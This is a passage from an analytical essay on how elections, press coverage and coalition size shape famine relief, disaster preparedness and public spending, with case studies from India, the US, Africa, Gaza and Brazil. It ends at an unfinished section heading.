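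The contrast between Hindi and regional-language papers is less sharp than it sounds. For floods, the estimated effect of Hindi papers was larger, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Hindi was also the main newspaper language in states such as Uttar Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh, where regional-language papers hardly circulated, so the comparison is partly between the Hindi-speaking north and the rest of India.

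Besley and Burgess also used newspaper ownership as an instrumental variable for circulation. Readers may distrust a newspaper that a political party owns, so more party ownership should reduce circulation, and in the data it did. The method assumes that ownership affects relief only through circulation. It gave larger estimates of circulation's effect on relief than the simple comparison did.

That assumption is hard to believe. Parties may buy or start newspapers where politics is especially fierce or corrupt, and fierce or corrupt politics could affect relief directly. In Besley and Burgess's test, the different kinds of ownership gave consistent answers, but all of them could share the same flaw. The instrument is also weak. Its F-statistic, which measures how well ownership predicts circulation, was between 5.7 and 5.9, and economists usually look for at least 10. The ownership data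 also count titles, so a party paper with 500 readers counts as much as one with 500,000.

The language results are therefore better evidence than the ownership results. Neither establishes the whole chain in the model, because Besley and Burgess did not observe what voters knew about relief or whether it changed their votes. Extra relief may also go to the wrong places. Tarquinio (2020) found that drought relief in three Indian states was associated with higher farm output, but also found signs that political motives distorted who received it.

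### Famines and freedom of expression

The famine researcher Alex de Waal compared famines with press freedom more widely in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025). He used freedom of expression scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that rates countries' political institutions. The scores run from 0 to 1 and go back to 1900.

India's score rose sharply after independence, and its famines became smaller and rarer. De Waal then added six countries that other scholars had used to test Sen's claim: Bangladesh, China, North Korea, Malawi, Niger and Sudan. Most of the deadliest famines, including China's, struck when scores were low. The famines that struck when a country scored 0.5 or more each killed fewer than 100,000 people, except for one in southern Sudan in 1988. In a larger set of cases, very few famines occurred in countries that scored above their regional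 average.

De Waal suggests that the exceptions involved governments that could not act or victims who belonged to politically weak minorities. Both explanations are plausible, but he chose them after seeing which cases did not fit, much like dismissing a counterexample because the democracy was not "functioning". The charts also leave out censored countries that avoided famine, so they cannot show how much censorship raises the risk. War and state collapse can cause both censorship and famine. But governments that censor also obstruct efforts to collect data on hunger, which could hide some famines and make the association look weaker than it is.

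De Waal gets the dates wrong when he explains one Indian exception. He counts a famine in Maharashtra in 1973 and says it struck as India was "descending into a short-lived period of emergency". But Indira Gandhi's government didn't declare the Emergency and impose press censorship until June 1975. That censorship therefore can't explain any famine deaths in the Maharashtra drought, which struck while India had elections and a fairly free press.

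### Harms that make little news

News coverage can change what officials do, even for people who cannot vote in their elections. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States. A storm in India in May 1999 killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. American network news did not cover the storm, and its victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm had struck India on a quieter news day. The networks covered it, and the US ambassador declared a disaster two days later.

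To test whether news coverage itself affected relief, Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympic Games and other big stories as instruments. The Olympics take up time on the evening news but have nothing to do with how much help disaster victims need. The US government was less likely to give relief when a disaster coincided with the Games or other heavy news, even after accounting for how many people were killed or affected. This is stronger evidence for the effect of news than the Indian ownership data, but it does not show why officials respond. They might fear public pressure, want good publicity or take coverage as a sign that Americans care.

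Eisensee and Strömberg also found that a drought has to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) reports nearly the same ratio for food shortages. More recent coverage has a similar slant. In *Media Coverage of Disasters* (2025), Fetzer and Garg analysed 135 million articles from 123 countries and found that foreign earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more attention than foreign droughts or floods. Both studies concern foreign disasters, though, and a regional paper has more reason to report a failed harvest nearby.

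Chronic hunger gets even less coverage than drought. Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, argue that elections can make the neglect of such problems worse. In their model, a government divides its effort between two public goods, and voters judge its ability from the results:

result = ability + effort + luck

Luck affects child nutrition more than famine prevention, because nutrition also depends on wages, disease and parents' schooling. Voters can therefore learn more about a government from whether people starve in a drought. If the variance of luck is four times as large for nutrition, sensible voters judging the government will give a change in nutrition a quarter of the weight they give to famine. An incumbent who wants to look able will then put more effort into preventing famine, even if voters care equally about both.

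Mani and Mukand find that more political competition widens this gap at first and narrows it only at high levels of democracy. That would explain how a country can prevent famine but tolerate chronic hunger even if its voters care about hungry children. Governments would have the same reason to neglect any harm that builds up slowly and has many causes, including some harms that AI might do. However, Mani and Mukand already knew about this pattern when they built their model, so India's record is not an independent test of it.

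### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Governments can also respond well to visible disasters while doing too little to prevent them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with their votes for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, while preparedness spending included flood defences, emergency planning and training for firefighters.

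Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the party's share of the vote, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

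Neglecting preparedness was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated how far disaster damage fell in counties that had received preparedness money over the previous two election cycles. They found that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in one four-year cycle. Because a levee lasts longer than four years, they added later savings, discounted at 4% a year and with the works losing 6% of their value annually, and reached a total of about $15. The 95% range is wide, very roughly $3 to $27, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. These figures are averages over past projects, and the next project would probably save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones.

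Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, which may help explain the result. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won no votes. Less than half of one percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that reached them personally. Impatience in the usual sense does not explain the result, since voters gave as much credit for relief early in a presidential term as just before an election.

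Voters in India show a similar preference. Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues, in *How do voters respond to welfare vis-à-vis public good programs?*, surveyed rural households in West Bengal and found that people rewarded politicians for private welfare benefits but not for local public goods, although they said they had benefited from both. Relief during a food crisis is often a private benefit, such as a ration or a day's wages, while the clean water and drainage that prevent much malnutrition and disease are public goods.

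### Whether voters are the problem

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters want disaster relief and don't care about prevention. It reports surveys of 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

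Respondents then rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

Because people may give surveys the answer that sounds responsible, Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 disaster-prevention referendums that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all general-election referendums referred by legislatures over a similar period. With only 11 cases, that difference amounts to less than one referendum. The results show that voters will approve money for prevention about as readily as for other things, but not that they prefer it.

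The two sets of findings are compatible. Survey respondents knew exactly what each governor had spent, and referendum voters also see the spending they are voting on, but few people in an ordinary election know whether the president paid for a flood wall. Gilens and colleagues suggest that prevention gets too little publicity, partly because officials wrongly think voters don't care about it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that also identifies a lack of information as a cause, and finds that living through a disaster makes little difference.

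Healy and Malhotra themselves report some evidence for this explanation. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities preparedness grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the governing Democrats' vote held up about 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. The agency chose the communities, so other differences could explain this. Among preparedness projects generally, larger ones won no more votes than small ones, but Healy and Malhotra had no data on how much coverage any of them received.

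Public concern about prevention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain so large a drop.

Better-informed voters might also still get too little prevention. In the model in Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), only politicians know their own motives. Fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates. Gilens and colleagues link this argument to the suspicion that officials will waste or steal prevention money. When they presented that suspicion as a reason to favour relief, respondents found it less persuasive than several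 other reasons. For the United States, then, scarce publicity looks like the better explanation, and the remedy would be for newspapers to report on flood defences before a flood.

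## Why governments neglect groups they do not need

In Besley and Burgess's model, a small vulnerable group has less protection than a large one, and people who can't vote have none. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with three colleagues, extends this reasoning to dictatorships as well as democracies by focusing on how many supporters a ruler needs.

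### The arithmetic of a small coalition

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system with two numbers, the size of its selectorate (*S*) and the size of its winning coalition (*W*). The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group of those people whose support would keep the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and *W* depends on the voting rules. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members and the winning coalition a few powerful officials and generals.

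Leaders can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to chosen people. Suppose a leader has a budget of 100. Divided among the leader's supporters, it gives each of them 100/*W*. Spent on a public good, it gives everyone in the country something worth 2. Supporters prefer the private payment when

100/*W* > 2, which means *W* < 50

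Suppose a leader can either divide 100 among their supporters or spend it on a public good worth 2 to each person in the country. With 10 supporters, each gets 10 privately instead of 2. With 100 supporters, each would get only 1, so the public good is the better way to keep them loyal. In a country of 1,000 people, the public good is worth 2,000 in total, yet a leader with 40 supporters will give it up to hand out 100, because each supporter then gets 2.5 instead of 2. The welfare of the other 960 people has no effect on who holds office, so the leader can neglect them without disliking them. The switch to the public good at 50 supporters is sudden because this example makes the choice all or nothing. In the full model, leaders provide a mixture that shifts towards public goods as the number of supporters they need grows.

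The size of the selectorate affects how much leaders must spend to keep their supporters. Someone who helps a challenger take power may not get a place in the next coalition, and the chance of getting one is *W*/*S*. Suppose the leader has 10 supporters, a challenger can offer each of them 10 this year, and they value all later years together as much as this one. To keep them, the leader must pay each an amount *g* every year, where

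2*g* = 10 + (*W*/*S*)*g*

The left side is the value of staying loyal, and the right side is the challenger's offer plus the chance of being paid later. If the selectorate has 20 members, *g* is about 6.7 and the leader keeps 33 of the 100. If it has 1,000 members, *g* is about 5 and the leader keeps 50. A reform that lets many more people vote but leaves the same few in control of the outcome can therefore make a ruler more secure.

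The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. In a 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues reported that countries with larger coalitions had faster growth, higher literacy and longer lives. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious flaw in the book's statistical method. Coalition size and democracy scores rise and fall together, but the method attributed their shared effect entirely to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, 33 of the 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times the corrected figure. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues accepted the criticism of the method but maintained that coalition size predicts what governments provide.

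Comparing districts within one country avoids some of these problems. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, found that districts with smaller winning coalitions got more private goods, such as maize vouchers, while those with larger coalitions got more public goods, including better access to health care and electricity.

### Relief that costs other people money

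Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, apply similar reasoning to famine. They point out, against Sen, that relief can lose a government votes as well as win them. If the government buys grain in unaffected districts, food prices rise there. Opening the market to imports hurts farmers, and public works cost taxpayers money.

Suppose a drought hits 10% of voters, and 40% of them will abandon a government that does nothing. Doing nothing would then lose the government 4% of the vote. If relief would drive away 5% of everyone else, providing it would lose 4.5%, so a government that cares only about votes will do nothing. If the drought hits 20% of voters instead, doing nothing would lose 8% and relief only 4%, so the same government would provide relief. Food aid from abroad also makes governments more likely to act, because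 it helps the hungry without immediately taking much from anyone else in the country.

Dictators face the same choice, but they can compensate the few members of the elite whose farms or businesses suffer and leave everyone else to starve. An elected government usually has too many affected voters to compensate individually, so if it acts at all, it is more likely to offer relief to everyone who needs it.

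Plümper and Neumayer tested their theory on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. They recorded famine deaths in only 35 of about 2,400 country-years, nine of them in democracies. The average toll in those 35 cases was about 43,000 in democracies and 82,000 in autocracies. Sudan's 1988 famine, with 250,000 deaths, accounts for most of the democratic average, and Bangladesh's 1974 famine, with 1.5 million, accounts for most of the autocratic one. Counting Bangladesh as an autocracy is questionable, because it elected a government in 1973 and became a one-party state only in January 1975. Counting it as a democracy in 1974 would reverse the comparison, with averages of about 190,000 in democracies and 25,000 in autocracies.

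The main regression accounts for income, population, civil war and the number of people in need. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of political rights was associated with avoiding a little over half of deaths. Food aid reduced deaths more when a famine affected a larger share of the population, and this interaction was about four times as strong in democracies. The model still predicts many deaths in democracies that get no food aid.

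These results rest on few famines and poor data. When Plümper and Neumayer used another common measure of democracy and a simpler statistical model, democracy's separate effect was no longer clear, although its link with the effectiveness of food aid remained. They also added random errors of up to 50% to about 15% of the death tolls, which changed the results little. But that check does not cover errors that differ by regime. If democracies count people in need more generously, for instance, their relief will look more effective than it was. The analysis also leaves out North Korea's famine of the 1990s, which killed an estimated 600,000 to 3.5 million people, because data were missing. Officials and soldiers there took much of the food aid, and the government cut off whole regions that it did not need for its own survival.

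### Bihar in 1966-67

Bihar, a poor state in northern India, was one of Sen's examples of a famine averted. In late 1966 its main harvest failed after a drought, and grain output for the year was about half of normal. Five of the 17 districts produced less than 30% of normal (Myhrvold-Hanssen 2003, *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*). A survey in May 1967 found that farmers in the worst-hit areas were eating about 1,840 calories a day and labourers only 1,210.

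Official records imply about 50,000 extra deaths in 1966 and 175,000 in 1967, or 1 and 3.5 per thousand in a population of about 50 million. The two years total 225,000, roughly a tenth of Bengal's toll in 1943, though Plümper and Neumayer present the two figures as a range. The true figure could be very different. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna thought the records of total deaths were too poor to establish a large excess or rule one out. They trusted the records of infant deaths more, and those show larger increases in the districts that the drought hit hardest. Drèze found little evidence for official boasts that nobody had starved.

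The Congress party governed both Bihar and India as a whole, but the two governments quarrelled over the crisis. Plümper and Neumayer, drawing on work by the political scientist Paul Brass, write that the central government considered the state's leaders incompetent and at first refused to accept how bad things were. *The Political Uses of Crisis* (Brass, 1986) says that the governments and agencies involved accepted only gradually and reluctantly how serious the situation was.

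On 29 November 1966, the central government acknowledged in Parliament that Bihar had asked for more grain, but said that Uttar Pradesh was suffering just as badly and that four other states were also short (Parliament of India, 1966). The central pool had to supply them all and meet existing rationing commitments. This fits the theory that relief for one group leaves less for others, but it also suggests a less cynical explanation, that few states had much grain to spare. India was in its second consecutive year of severe crop failure, and national grain output was nearly 20% below its recent average.

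Bihar's government wanted more grain but refused to declare a famine before the February 1967 election. Plümper and Neumayer say that a new government declared the famine after winning that election. They date the election to November 1967, which must be wrong because Myhrvold-Hanssen dates the declaration to 20 April 1967, about two months after the February vote.

Voters in Bihar removed a Congress government that had handled the crisis badly, though Congress also lost power in several other states that year, so the drought may not have been the reason. But the approaching election had also given that government a motive to deny the famine, since politicians who expect voters to punish a famine may try to hide it instead of preventing it.

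About 2.5 million tons of grain, most of it American food aid, eventually reached the affected areas. This was roughly half of what the state had requested. Nobody can know whether India would have found enough grain without that aid, so Bihar is weak evidence that electoral pressure alone prevents mass starvation.

### When food aid falls

Gamso (2024), in *Food Aid Shocks and Food Insecurity*, found that democratic leaders protected food security after sharp cuts in food aid, while authoritarian leaders did not. Like Sen, Gamso attributes the difference to elected leaders' fear of voters.

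The study covers 110 countries from 2000 to 2020. Gamso's *Hunger Rises as Food Aid Falls*, in Food Manufacturing, illustrates the results with two of them. In Eswatini, an absolute monarchy, the undernourished share of the population rose by about 2 percentage points after aid fell in 2010. In Mongolia, a democracy, that share fell by about 3 points after a cut in 2007. Mongolia's economy was growing fast at the time, which could explain the improvement without any special effort by its leaders. Donors may also cut aid because a country no longer needs it, and if they do this more often in democracies, democracies will seem to cope with cuts better than they do.

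Gamso's result is compatible with Plümper and Neumayer's warning about democracies without food aid. Gamso examines undernourishment across a whole country, while Plümper and Neumayer examine deaths in famines, which usually strike one region. A government could keep the national average steady by protecting most voters while a small minority went hungry.

### Famines under elected governments

Counts of famines in democracies vary widely. *State Legitimacy and Famines in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Sutter 2011) lists 126 famines in 36 countries between 1980 and 2005, 32 of them in democracies. A World Peace Foundation analysis of 22 African famines since independence counts only one in a democracy, in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016.

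Sutter's total is about one famine for every seven country-years, so it must include many crises that killed few people. The list of 32 includes Botswana in 1982, although Drèze used Botswana as an example of successful famine prevention. It also includes Somalia four times, when no government controlled the country, and South Africa in 1986 and 1988, when the Black majority could not vote in national elections. The World Peace Foundation's count is more plausible for major famines, but it needs to be compared with how rarely African countries were democracies in those decades. War also complicates the count, since 17 of the 22 famines happened during conflicts.

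A government may fail to stop a famine because it can't or because it has little reason to try. *Famines and Economics* (Ravallion, 1996) treats weak, unprepared government and a closed political system as separate risks. Malawi's famine of 2002 was mainly a failure of capacity. Officials had overestimated the harvest of root crops and sold off the national grain reserve, so there was little to distribute when food ran short. Estimates of deaths range from several hundred to a few thousand. Sutter cites research attributing the famine to a fragile state and dependence on food aid. More electoral pressure might have made officials more careful beforehand but could not have restocked the reserve in time.

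Niger's food crisis in 2005 is a mixed case. Drought and locusts had damaged the previous year's harvest, and the government of one of the world's poorest countries could not have paid for a large relief effort alone. But it was slow to hand out free food, preferring to sell grain at subsidised prices. President Mamadou Tandja told the BBC in August 2005 that his people looked well fed. He had won re-election in December 2004, and with the next presidential election years away, he had little immediate reason to fear hungry voters.

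Sudan also had an elected government in 1988, but it was fighting a civil war against rebels in the south, where the famine struck. The war had prevented voting in much of the region in the 1986 election. Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly and that the press largely ignored them. Relief for the south would have won the government few votes, and its supporters might have objected to feeding an area the rebels relied on. Fighting made deliveries difficult, and both sides obstructed them. But when the two sides agreed in 1989 to let the United Nations bring in supplies, large amounts of food got through, so physical obstacles do not fully explain the earlier failure.

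The Nigerian famine was similar in some ways. The Islamist group Boko Haram blocked aid and destroyed food supplies, but according to the World Peace Foundation, people in the north-east also had little effective representation in national politics.

### People outside the electorate

When potato blight struck Ireland in 1845, the country was part of the United Kingdom and had about 100 members in Parliament at Westminster. Roughly one million people died in the famine, most of them labourers and smallholders whom property rules barred from voting. In the summer of 1847, government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. The government then closed them before the famine was over and made Irish property owners pay for relief through local taxes. Keeping the kitchens open would have cost British taxpayers more, and they had far more influence in Parliament than the Irish poor.

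In 1943, Bengal's people had no representatives in the Parliament to which the British cabinet answered. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* quotes the diary of Amery, the cabinet's India minister, who wrote that Winston Churchill considered the starvation of "anyhow under-fed Bengalis" less serious than that of "sturdy Greeks". Amery thought this might be right as far as the war was concerned. By that reasoning, people's claim to food depended on how useful they were to the war effort.

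Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections, but in 2025 Israel controlled the crossings their food came through. It stopped all deliveries for about 11 weeks from early March, during its war with Hamas. On 22 August, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed system for assessing food crises, reported a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. The IPC estimated that more than half a million people across Gaza faced catastrophic hunger.

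Israel said there was no famine and accused the IPC of relying on information from Hamas, ignoring recent aid deliveries and lowering its threshold for malnutrition. The IPC replied that it had used an established standard based on measurements of children's arms, which has a lower threshold than the one based on weight and height. In December, after a ceasefire in October, the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine. Gaza's residents could not vote against Israel's government over its decisions about food, and Hamas, which ruled the territory, had not faced an election since 2006.

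Outsiders sometimes get help because voters or foreign governments care about them, as when news coverage of a distant disaster prompts aid. But this help depends on concern that can fade or give way to other priorities. Voters whose support a government doesn't need are in a similar position. The vote protects groups whose support rulers need rather than everyone their decisions affect, and automation might leave rulers needing the support of far fewer people.

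## What happened when more people got the vote

If governments look after the people whose support they need, a group should be treated better once it wins the vote, provided its votes can affect who governs. Countries have often extended the vote in stages, to some states or towns years before others, which gives researchers natural experiments. Many of the new voters were poorer than the existing ones, and economists have a standard model for predicting how such voters will use their votes.

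### A vote on taxes

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published the best-known version of the model in 1981. Suppose a town has three equally large groups of people, with incomes of 10, 20 and 60. The government taxes everyone at the same rate and divides the money equally. The average income is 30, so at a tax rate *t* each person gains or loses

*t* × (30 − income)

At a rate of 30%, the results are:

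| Income | Tax paid | Benefit received | Income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 20 | 6 | 9 | 23 |
| 60 | 18 | 9 | 51 |

If only the richest group can vote, there will be no tax. If everyone can vote, two thirds of the town will support the tax. The people in the middle decide the outcome, because neither the rich nor the poor has a majority without them. Economists call the person in the middle the median voter.

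So far, the median voter should want a tax of 100%, which would leave everyone with 30. In Meltzer and Richard's model, high taxes also discourage work, so voters stop well short of that. Suppose this loss reduces each person's benefit to 30(*t* − *t*²). Someone with income *y* then ends up with

*y*(1 − *t*) + 30(*t* − *t*²)

This is highest when *t* = (30 − *y*)/60. The middle group wants a rate of about 17%, the poorest wants 33%, and the richest still wants none. If poor people became a majority of voters, the tax rate would double.

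The prediction depends on the median voter earning less than the average. With incomes of 10, 35 and 45, the average is still 30, but the middle group would lose from the tax and vote against it. The prediction also depends on people knowing what they would gain and on politicians delivering what the median voter wants.

Real governments mostly provide particular services, such as schools and clinics, and voters can disagree about these even if they have the same income. Women's suffrage probably did little to change the median voter's income. If it changed policy, this was more likely because women wanted different things from government than men did.

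### Women's votes and child deaths

Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, while it was still a territory. Twenty-nine of the 48 states had granted it in some form before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole United States in 1920. In *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2006) used these dates to compare death rates across states and over time. Child mortality fell by 8-15% after women gained the vote. Fewer deaths from infectious diseases of childhood (diphtheria, meningitis and diarrhoeal disease) accounted for the entire fall.

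Women's organisations had been campaigning for hygiene in the home, including hand washing, boiling milk and breastfeeding, and they pressed governments to pay for more of this work. Miller found that state and local public health spending rose by roughly 20% after suffrage, but the size of the increase is uncertain. *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education* (Kose, Kuka and Shenhav, 2018) puts it at up to 36%, citing later work by Miller and others.

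States that chose to let women vote might have been improving child health anyway. Miller therefore compared them with the states that the Nineteenth Amendment forced to do so, and found no difference in the effect of suffrage. Miller also found no unusual change in child mortality just before women got the vote.

Kose and colleagues found that, in states with at least three years of earlier data, deaths of white children under five were already falling by about 5% a year relative to other states in the region before women could vote. A trend that steep could produce much of Miller's result within a few years. When they allowed each state its own trend, they still found that infant deaths fell after suffrage, mainly among white children. Suffrage probably saved some children, but Miller's estimate of 8-15% may be too high.

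Miller estimates that women's suffrage and its consequences account for nearly 10% of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930, so most of the fall had other causes.

The political effect may also have been brief. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave states matching money to teach mothers about health. According to a historian whom Miller quotes, politicians feared that women would vote as a bloc and punish anyone who opposed the programme. Moehling and Thomasson (2012), in *The Political Economy of Saving Mothers and Babies*, found that states' participation depended on when their women had gained the vote, but that this effect soon faded. The timing of suffrage had no influence on public health spending after Congress let the programme end in 1929. Women voted at only about half the rate of men in these years, so politicians may have learned that they had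 less to fear than they had thought.

### Who gained from better schools

Kose and colleagues followed the children into adulthood. They compared people born in the same region and year whose states had introduced women's suffrage at different times. They counted someone as fully exposed if women could vote from that person's birth to age 15. People already over 15 when women gained the vote should have gained no schooling from it, and on average they did not.

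Full exposure added about 0.9 years of schooling for black children and almost a year for white children in the South. White children in the Northeast gained about half a year and those in the West about a quarter. The average for all white children was close to zero, so white children in the Midwest, the remaining region, probably gained nothing or got less schooling.

The gains were largest where children had been getting the least education. Kose and colleagues' estimate for the whole population is roughly

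extra years of schooling = 2.53 − 0.28 × average years before suffrage

Full exposure added about 0.85 years of school in a state where people had averaged six years, but nothing in a state where they had averaged nine.

Black children's gains are surprising, because literacy tests, poll taxes and the threat of violence kept most black women in the South from voting. The most likely explanation is that school budgets grew and black schools got part of the money. City spending on schools rose by about 14% within five years of suffrage. The rise appeared faster in the South, but the difference was not statistically clear. In county records from South Carolina and Georgia, a 10% increase in school spending was associated with increases of 10% for white schools and 5-6% for black schools.

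People without the vote can therefore benefit when new voters want a service that reaches others too, but officials favour voters first and leave them the remainder. Black children in the South got more schooling, but as adults they earned no more than before, and possibly less, which Kose and colleagues attribute to poor schools and discrimination by employers. White Southerners who had grown up under women's suffrage earned about 22% more, and black people born outside the South were more likely to have paid work.

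### State money after the Voting Rights Act

Black Southerners gained effective voting rights in 1965, when the Voting Rights Act abolished the literacy tests that seven of the eleven Southern states still used. Officials had applied these tests so unfairly that black applicants who could read often failed. In Mississippi, fewer than 8% of black adults had been able to register before the act, but by 1967 black registration was above 50% in every Southern state, according to NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012).

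To separate the act's effect from the other changes of the 1960s, Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, combined three comparisons of state grants to counties: before and after the act, between counties with larger and smaller black populations, and between states with and without literacy tests. A national change that helped black communities everywhere would have shown up in both groups of states. Abolishing the tests should have had an extra effect only in states that had used them, and most of all in counties where many black people lived.

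In the states that had used literacy tests, each additional 10 percentage points in a county's black population was associated with about 5% more state money per person over the next decade and a half. For the average county in those states, this came to an increase of 12.4%. State grants had provided nearly 40% of local government revenue in the South, so the increase was worth roughly 5% of an average local budget.

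About three quarters of this money was for education. The grants went to local governments, not to black residents, so counties could still have spent the money on white children. But Cascio and Washington found that more black teenagers were enrolled in school in the same areas and the quality of black children's education improved.

Black Southerners still held very few seats in state legislatures, so the money came mostly from white politicians who wanted their votes. George Wallace promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, but in his 1971 inaugural speech he said the state belonged to black and white people alike. Black voters were a minority in every state, but a governor could give them schools and roads without siding with them on segregation.

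The result still depends on the two groups of states having been on similar paths, and it covers only eleven states. Cascio and Washington found similar trends in state grants before the act, and their results held up when they accounted for differences in school desegregation, black activism and the redrawing of electoral districts. Their study also concerns how states divided their money. Counties with few black residents may have received less than they otherwise would have, so the figures do not show that Southern governments became more generous overall.

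### Brazil's electronic ballot

Millions of Brazilians had the right to vote in the 1990s but could not use it effectively. Voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, but 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In the 1998 election, voters in São Paulo chose from 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Officials threw out ballots they could not match to a candidate.

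The government then introduced a voting machine with a telephone-style keypad. It displayed the candidate's photograph and warned people who had typed an invalid number. In 1998 there were not enough machines for everyone, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them, except in four states, where every municipality used them.

Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, used this cut-off in a regression discontinuity. About 78% of the votes cast in state legislative elections were valid just below the cut-off, and the share was 12 percentage points higher just above it, although turnout was no higher. The machines made a bigger difference in places with more illiterate adults, and the additional valid votes went disproportionately to left-wing parties.

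Fujiwara had to compare whole states to test whether this changed policy, because the election had chosen state and federal officials. A state with 80% of its voters in large municipalities would have switched those voters to machines in 1998 and the other 20% in 2002, when the rest of the country changed over. A state with 30% of its voters in large municipalities would have switched 30% in 1998 and 70% in 2002. If the machines affected policy, health spending should have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. Few other influences would have reversed direction on the same schedule.

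The share of state budgets spent on health followed this pattern. Switching from paper ballots to voting machines raised it by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, from an average of about 10%. Richer Brazilians often used private doctors, so this mainly helped the poor. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share making at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and low-weight births fell by about 5 per 1,000 births. Fujiwara found no clear change among more educated mothers.

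The evidence for the effect on spending is stronger than the evidence for the effects on health. Brazil has only 27 states, and four did not follow the cut-off rule. Leaving out those four barely changes the estimate for health spending, but it halves the estimated increase in prenatal visits. Neither that increase nor the fall in low-weight births can then be distinguished from chance.

Fujiwara also found no clear increase in total state spending. The extra money for health came mostly from cuts to a budget category called "administration and planning". Those cuts might have reduced waste, or they might have hit useful programmes that the accounts do not list separately.

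*Free or fair elections?* (2020), a study of municipalities, is more pessimistic. It reports that giving poorer people an effective vote did not necessarily increase public spending. The number of registered voters also grew faster in municipalities that used the voting machines, which suggests that some people were illegally voting more than once. Because the machines made it harder to cheat while counting votes, dishonest politicians may have turned to cheating at the polls.

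Faster growth in registration is only indirect evidence of fraud, and Fujiwara found no jump in registration at the cut-off in either 1998 or 2002. The Brazilian Report, a news outlet, says that no fraud involving the machines has been documented in 16 nationwide votes. That is reassuring about the technology, but an accurate machine would still count both votes if someone voted twice. If there was ballot stuffing, some of the apparent growth in participation was not real, but ballot stuffing would not easily explain why valid votes rose most where more people were illiterate.

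### Seats reserved for women

In the simplest median-voter model, it makes no difference who holds office, because every candidate has to offer what the median voter wants. India was a good place to test this because a 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council headships for women, and the rules for choosing which councils came close to a lottery.

In a 2004 study, Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared 265 of these councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. In both states, women complained more than men about drinking water, and councils whose top position was reserved for a woman invested more in it. In West Bengal, women also complained more about roads, and the reserved councils built more of them. In Rajasthan, men complained more about roads, and the reserved councils spent less on them.

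Village women had been able to vote for decades, so the vote alone had not given their priorities full weight. The study shows that spending followed the needs women stated, which differed between the two states, rather than a general idea of what women want. It does not establish that villages became better off overall, since more money for wells can mean less for roads.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020) studied 3,167 Brazilian municipalities and found that deaths of children under five fell more where women won office. But voters chose these women, so places that started electing women may also have been changing in other ways that helped children. Kose and colleagues cite research finding that electing women to local office in the United States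 had little effect on spending.

### Ratepayers against sewers

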